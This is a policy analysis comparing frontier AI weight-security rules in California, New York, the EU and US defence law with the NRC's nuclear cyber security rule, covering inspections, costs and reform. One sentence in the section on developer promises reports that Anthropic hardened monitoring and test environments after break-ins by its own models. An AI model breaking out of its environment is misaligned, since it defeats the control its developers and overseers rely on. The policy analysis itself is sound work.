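California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but developers must follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer can therefore comply by promising modest security and delivering it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the 10^26 threshold.

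New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The European Union's AI Act sets an actual standard. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which is about as vague as the nuclear rule's "high assurance". The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

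The EU's 2025 code of practice adds detail for companies that choose to sign it. A signatory must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also consider any other attackers it expects, which could include foreign governments, though they are not part of the minimum. The code's more specific measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights.

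AI developers, like the nuclear industry, already have a template to work from. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on the EU code and provides sample wording with placeholders for a developer to fill in. Unlike the Nuclear Energy Institute's template, it has no regulator's approval, and METR cautioned that it might not fully adhere to the code.

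US defence procurement law is moving towards a binding security standard for some AI developers. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to write its requirements into the department's contracts. This resembles RAND's procurement option but applies to only one department.

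Three proposals on frontier AI were still before Congress in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from RAND's SAFE-AI. No general federal statute then specified how well developers had to guard their weights.

### What developers promise

The companies' own commitments vary most on state attackers. When Anthropic activated stronger protections for a new model in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required stronger security controls for models rated "High" in capability, but did not tie those controls to RAND's levels.

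Google DeepMind did use those levels in its 2025 framework. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. But it presented some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. Google DeepMind, which a mandate would bind, was thus making an argument close to the competitive argument for one.

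Developers have also strengthened their security in response to incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures that followed break-ins by its models, including closer monitoring and hardened environments for training and testing. Outside partners must now meet requirements before running unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

A developer can weaken such a promise without anyone's permission. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A nuclear licensee needs the NRC's approval before weakening its cyber security plan.

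## What the rule's record shows

Both sides of the AI debate can cite the rule's history. Every operating US nuclear plant now has a cyber security plan, and government inspectors regularly check whether staff follow it. But the programme took about twelve years to implement fully, and for seven of those years the NRC faced a formal complaint that the rule covered far too many devices.

### A long list of devices

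In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule. It wanted plants to protect only the systems needed to prevent damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel, plus any whose failure would trigger an emergency shutdown. It argued that the existing wording made plants protect hundreds to thousands of devices, most of which had no direct connection to sabotage even if an attacker took them over. Its examples were fax machines, hand-held calibration devices, radios, pagers and certain calculators. One commenter who supported the petition added backup valve indicators, which operators may consult when something goes wrong. The commenter said inspectors' reading of the rule added hundreds of such components to a plant's list.

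The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its refusal in August 2021 in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems*. It argued mainly that attackers can do harm indirectly. A device that cannot damage the core may still give an attacker a route to one that can. Emergency radios cannot cause a meltdown, but a plant needs them to limit the consequences of one. The agency also denied that the rule covered every device associated with a safety function, since each plant uses its own analysis to determine which ones need protection.

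The agency accepted that many plants had put too much on their lists, but it blamed the way they had applied the rule rather than the wording. Incentives help explain the long lists. A plant that leaves out a device it should have protected may be in violation, while a plant that includes a harmless one only spends more money, so a cautious compliance manager will include it.

The NRC and the industry dealt with the problem through guidance. The Nuclear Energy Institute revised its NEI 13-10 guidance so that plants could sort devices by the consequences of an attack. Some devices now need only a minimum set of controls, and plants can protect others, such as emergency equipment, by alternative means. If existing measures protect a device, the plant need not add more.

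An AI developer would face a worse version of the same problem, because an ordinary engineer's laptop may hold a password that could help an attacker reach the model weights. If a regulator treated every route to the weights as equally important, most of the company's computers would end up on the list. The regulator could avoid this by publishing grades at the start, with full controls for machines that hold readable weights and fewer for systems that could only bring an attacker a step closer to them. Nuclear plants got their grades only after they had drawn up long lists.

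### Twelve years to full implementation

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | NRC issues the final rule |
| November 2009 | Deadline for plans and proposed timetables |
| 2013 | Inspections begin |
| 2016 | First inspections of all licensees complete |
| 2017 to 2021 | Inspections of full implementation |
| 2022 | Routine inspections begin, every two years |
| 2026 | Interval lengthens to three years |

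Plants introduced their programmes in eight milestones, which let them learn from the early steps before finishing the later ones. When inspectors found violations in the first seven milestones, the NRC did not cite plants that had made a good-faith effort to comply. Some of these violations were failures to identify devices that needed protection, which the Nuclear Energy Institute took as evidence that the rule was unclear. The NRC replied that the milestones were partly intended to find such mistakes early.

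NRC staff reviewed the whole cyber programme between January and July 2019, before the inspections of full implementation had finished. They concluded that better guidance could solve the main problems, and the agency later cited their review when it refused the petition.

Phasing would make sense for AI developers too, but twelve years is far too long for an industry that replaces its leading models within months. The order of the steps would also matter more. A developer should first limit who can read the weights and how fast data can leave the network, and do most of the paperwork later. A regulator could still be lenient about fines during the early phases, but it should allow much less delay in fixing security weaknesses, since a theft is irreversible.

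### What inspectors found

The most detailed public account of the inspections is the *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), by the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. About four months before a visit, inspectors ask the plant for documents, which they use to choose a sample of systems. They then ask for details about the devices in those systems. Two inspectors spend a week on site, about 70 hours between them, with help from contractors. They walk through the plant, interview staff and present their findings on the last day. NRC staff from headquarters and all the regions then discuss the findings and may change or drop some.

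Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors found 339 deficiencies, or roughly three per inspection. These involved 73 controls, about half of the 147 in the industry's template. Cybersecurity produced more findings than any other area of plant security. The number of cybersecurity findings has fallen since 2022, but inspectors still find new problems at each site.

Some of the deficiencies may reflect disagreement about what the controls mean. Of the 55 operating plants, 54 based their plans on the Nuclear Energy Institute's template, but plants and inspectors interpreted the same controls differently. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania in 2025, the auditors watched the two sides repeatedly discuss how to evaluate particular controls. Neither the template nor the NRC's own guide explains how far a plant must go with each control. Plants learned the NRC's expectations from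 unrecorded conversations during inspections and at conferences.

The NRC also relies on a small and fairly inexperienced group of inspectors. At the time of the audit, it had 24 qualified cyber inspectors, who averaged about three years' experience, and eight had less than a year. The inspectors also cover other areas, such as electrical systems and fire protection. The NRC's contract with its outside experts included quarterly training for inspectors, but the agency had not asked for it because of scheduling problems.

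In a 2019 audit, the NRC's Inspector General was already warning that "demographic and resource constraints" worked against having enough cyber inspectors, according to MeriTalk's *NRC Facing Staffing Issues in Cyber, IG Says*. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2021) shows that the office had closed both of the audit's recommendations by September 2021.

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to visit, so it could manage with a small staff if it could hire people who understand AI systems. But it would need to visit more often. The NRC's move to a three-year interval will reduce its cyber inspections from 27 a year to 19. The longer interval may be tolerable at nuclear plants, since inspectors told the auditors that most plants' cyber programmes had not changed significantly since 2021. A frontier developer could build new data centres and train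 several generations of models in three years, so SAFE-AI's yearly audits are a better fit.

The disputes over controls also suggest that an approved template is not enough. An AI regulator should also publish anonymized examples of what passes and what fails, and add to them after each round of inspections. Otherwise, developers with the same plan could face different standards depending on who inspects them.

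### What compliance costs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) underestimated the cost of the rule. Two commenters on the 2014 petition complained that plants were paying substantially more than the agency had forecast in 2009. The NRC acknowledged this in 2021, explaining that plants had identified far more critical digital assets than it had expected. Its reply gave no corrected figure, so the actual cost per plant remains unclear.

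Plants had to document an assessment of each critical device, including those that could not damage the core. Commenters said the money went to this work, and some argued that it left less for upgrades that would have done more for safety. The NRC rejected the claim that the rule wasted resources, but expected the new guidance to shorten the lists of critical devices and reduce costs.

Inspections add to the expense. Plants pay for them through hourly fees, because Congress requires the NRC to recover as much of its budget as practicable from the companies it regulates. Plant staff must also gather documents, sometimes at short notice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined 109 initial requests and found 13 that required a response within 20 days, some in as few as eight. In a small survey of licensees, nine of 11 respondents said the initial request covered unnecessary or redundant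 information. The NRC already held some of it, including the plants' cybersecurity plans.

Overlapping regulators can raise costs further. Two commenters objected that companies with both nuclear and conventional power stations had to produce different kinds of evidence for different agencies. The NRC could not limit another agency's legal powers, but in 2015 it and the federal energy regulator agreed how to divide cyber oversight at nuclear plants. A federal AI law could reduce similar duplication by accepting documents that developers already prepare for California or the European Union.

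An AI regulator could also guard against the NRC's mistake at little expense by asking two or three developers to draw up a trial list of every system a draft rule would cover. If the lists turned out ten times longer than expected, the regulator could narrow the rule's scope or revise its cost estimate before anyone had to comply.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules and focus on credible risks. The NRC's resulting proposal, published in June 2026, would keep the basic structure of the cyber rule but remove about 19 percent of the controls in its guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71. The cuts are meant to focus the guide on safety and security rather than what the agency calls "general cybersecurity hygiene". Plants could also take credit for existing good practices that the guide does not mention.

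This cut may change little at existing plants, at least initially, because only one of the 55 based its plan on Regulatory Guide 5.71. The others would see a similar reduction only if the industry revised its template or they chose to rewrite their plans.

The proposal would also replace "high assurance" in the rule with "reasonable assurance". The NRC already treated the two phrases as equivalent, so the new wording should not by itself allow weaker protection, even though it sounds like a lower standard.

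For future plants, the more important change is that new applicants under the older licensing procedures could follow either 73.54 or a newer rule, section 73.110, which the NRC wrote for a separate licensing route that accommodates many kinds of reactor. *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the newer rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations as in force in July 2026, requires a plant to scale its cyber programme to the potential consequences of an attack. The plant starts from two outcomes: a release of radioactive material that would expose people off site to more than a set dose, and the failure of digital systems needed for physical security. It then protects the devices that could contribute to either.

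A small reactor that could never release that much radiation might therefore have far fewer devices to protect. This is closer to what the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted in 2014, although the proposal would explicitly keep support systems under 73.110.

The arguments against the 2014 petition apply to part of this change. Two opponents said that weaker protection for emergency systems was unacceptable, because a plant might be unable to notify emergency responders if an attacker disabled its communications. The NRC generally agreed. Section 73.110 mentions only the emergency functions performed by devices that prevent a large release. A literal reading might exclude a radio used to warn people after a release has begun.

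The NRC also asked the public whether changes in the wider package that were based on the record of existing plants should apply to new reactors with no such record. Its examples were guard drills, drug testing and reports on worker fatigue, not cybersecurity.

The NRC expects the package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. Those figures also cover changes to guard forces, drug testing, background checks and spent fuel storage, so they do not show how much plants would save on cybersecurity.

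The comment period closed on July 27, 2026. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the president's order, so the security proposal was still pending then.

Scaling protection to consequences would suit AI, because a stolen frontier model could do far more damage than a stolen spam filter. But the NRC can use a radiation dose as its threshold, while an AI regulator would have to rely on capability tests that are still developing. Section 73.110 also requires plants to include their analysis of consequences in their cybersecurity plans, whereas 73.54 lets plants keep that analysis on site for inspectors. A developer that wants lighter security for a model should likewise have to show the regulator why.

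### Whether plants are more secure

The public record does not show whether the rule has made plants harder to attack. In 2015 the NRC adopted section 73.77, which requires plants to report cyber events that harmed or could have harmed their safety, security or emergency functions. The NRC said in its 2026 proposal that no plant had ever made a report under that section.

Attacks may still have occurred. The NRC explained that plants had instead used the general reporting rules for safety and security events, but it did not say how many of those reports involved computers or whether any involved an attacker. Outsiders therefore cannot use section 73.77 to count cyber incidents. Plants also cannot report intrusions they have not noticed, and the section does not require them to report an attack on an office network that could not have affected the protected functions.

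The proposal would abolish the separate process for reporting cyber incidents and send those reports through the general reporting processes. This would match what plants already do, but it could make cyber incidents harder to count unless the NRC labels them. The proposed wording of 73.77 also covers only attacks that harmed a safety or security function, so plants would have to report near misses only if another rule required it.

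The inspection findings are not a good measure of security either. A deficiency could be a serious hole in a plant's defences or a disagreement about how to document a control. The total could fall because plants improved, because the NRC clarified its guidance, or because it carried out fewer inspections. With the longer interval between inspections, the number of findings will probably drop even if security stays the same.

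In 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General called the inspection programme "fundamentally robust", meaning that it had qualified inspectors, sound processes and enough resources. The auditors did not test whether a plant could stop a hacker. Brody reports in *NRC Inspector General Audits Agency’s Cybersecurity; Identifies Staffing Issues* that the 2019 audit found the programme lacked performance measures, partly for technical reasons.

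Even a reliable count of successful attacks would not show what effect the rule had. Plants keep their critical systems off the internet, as the rule encourages, but some might have done so without it. Hackers may also have preferred easier targets. Comparing nuclear plants with other regulated industries would help, but Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to rank regulatory regimes by the security they achieve.

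Plants test their guards more directly, by staging exercises against mock attackers. The 2026 proposal would extend this testing to cyber defences at plants that rely on engineered security features to meet the physical protection rule. An AI law could require such tests of every frontier developer from the start. Government teams could try to steal a harmless file as large as the real model weights, and the regulator could publish how often they succeeded across the industry without naming companies or describing their weaknesses. Developers would also need to report attempted thefts, including those they stopped, through a dedicated channel, because stealing a model leaves no broken equipment to reveal the loss.
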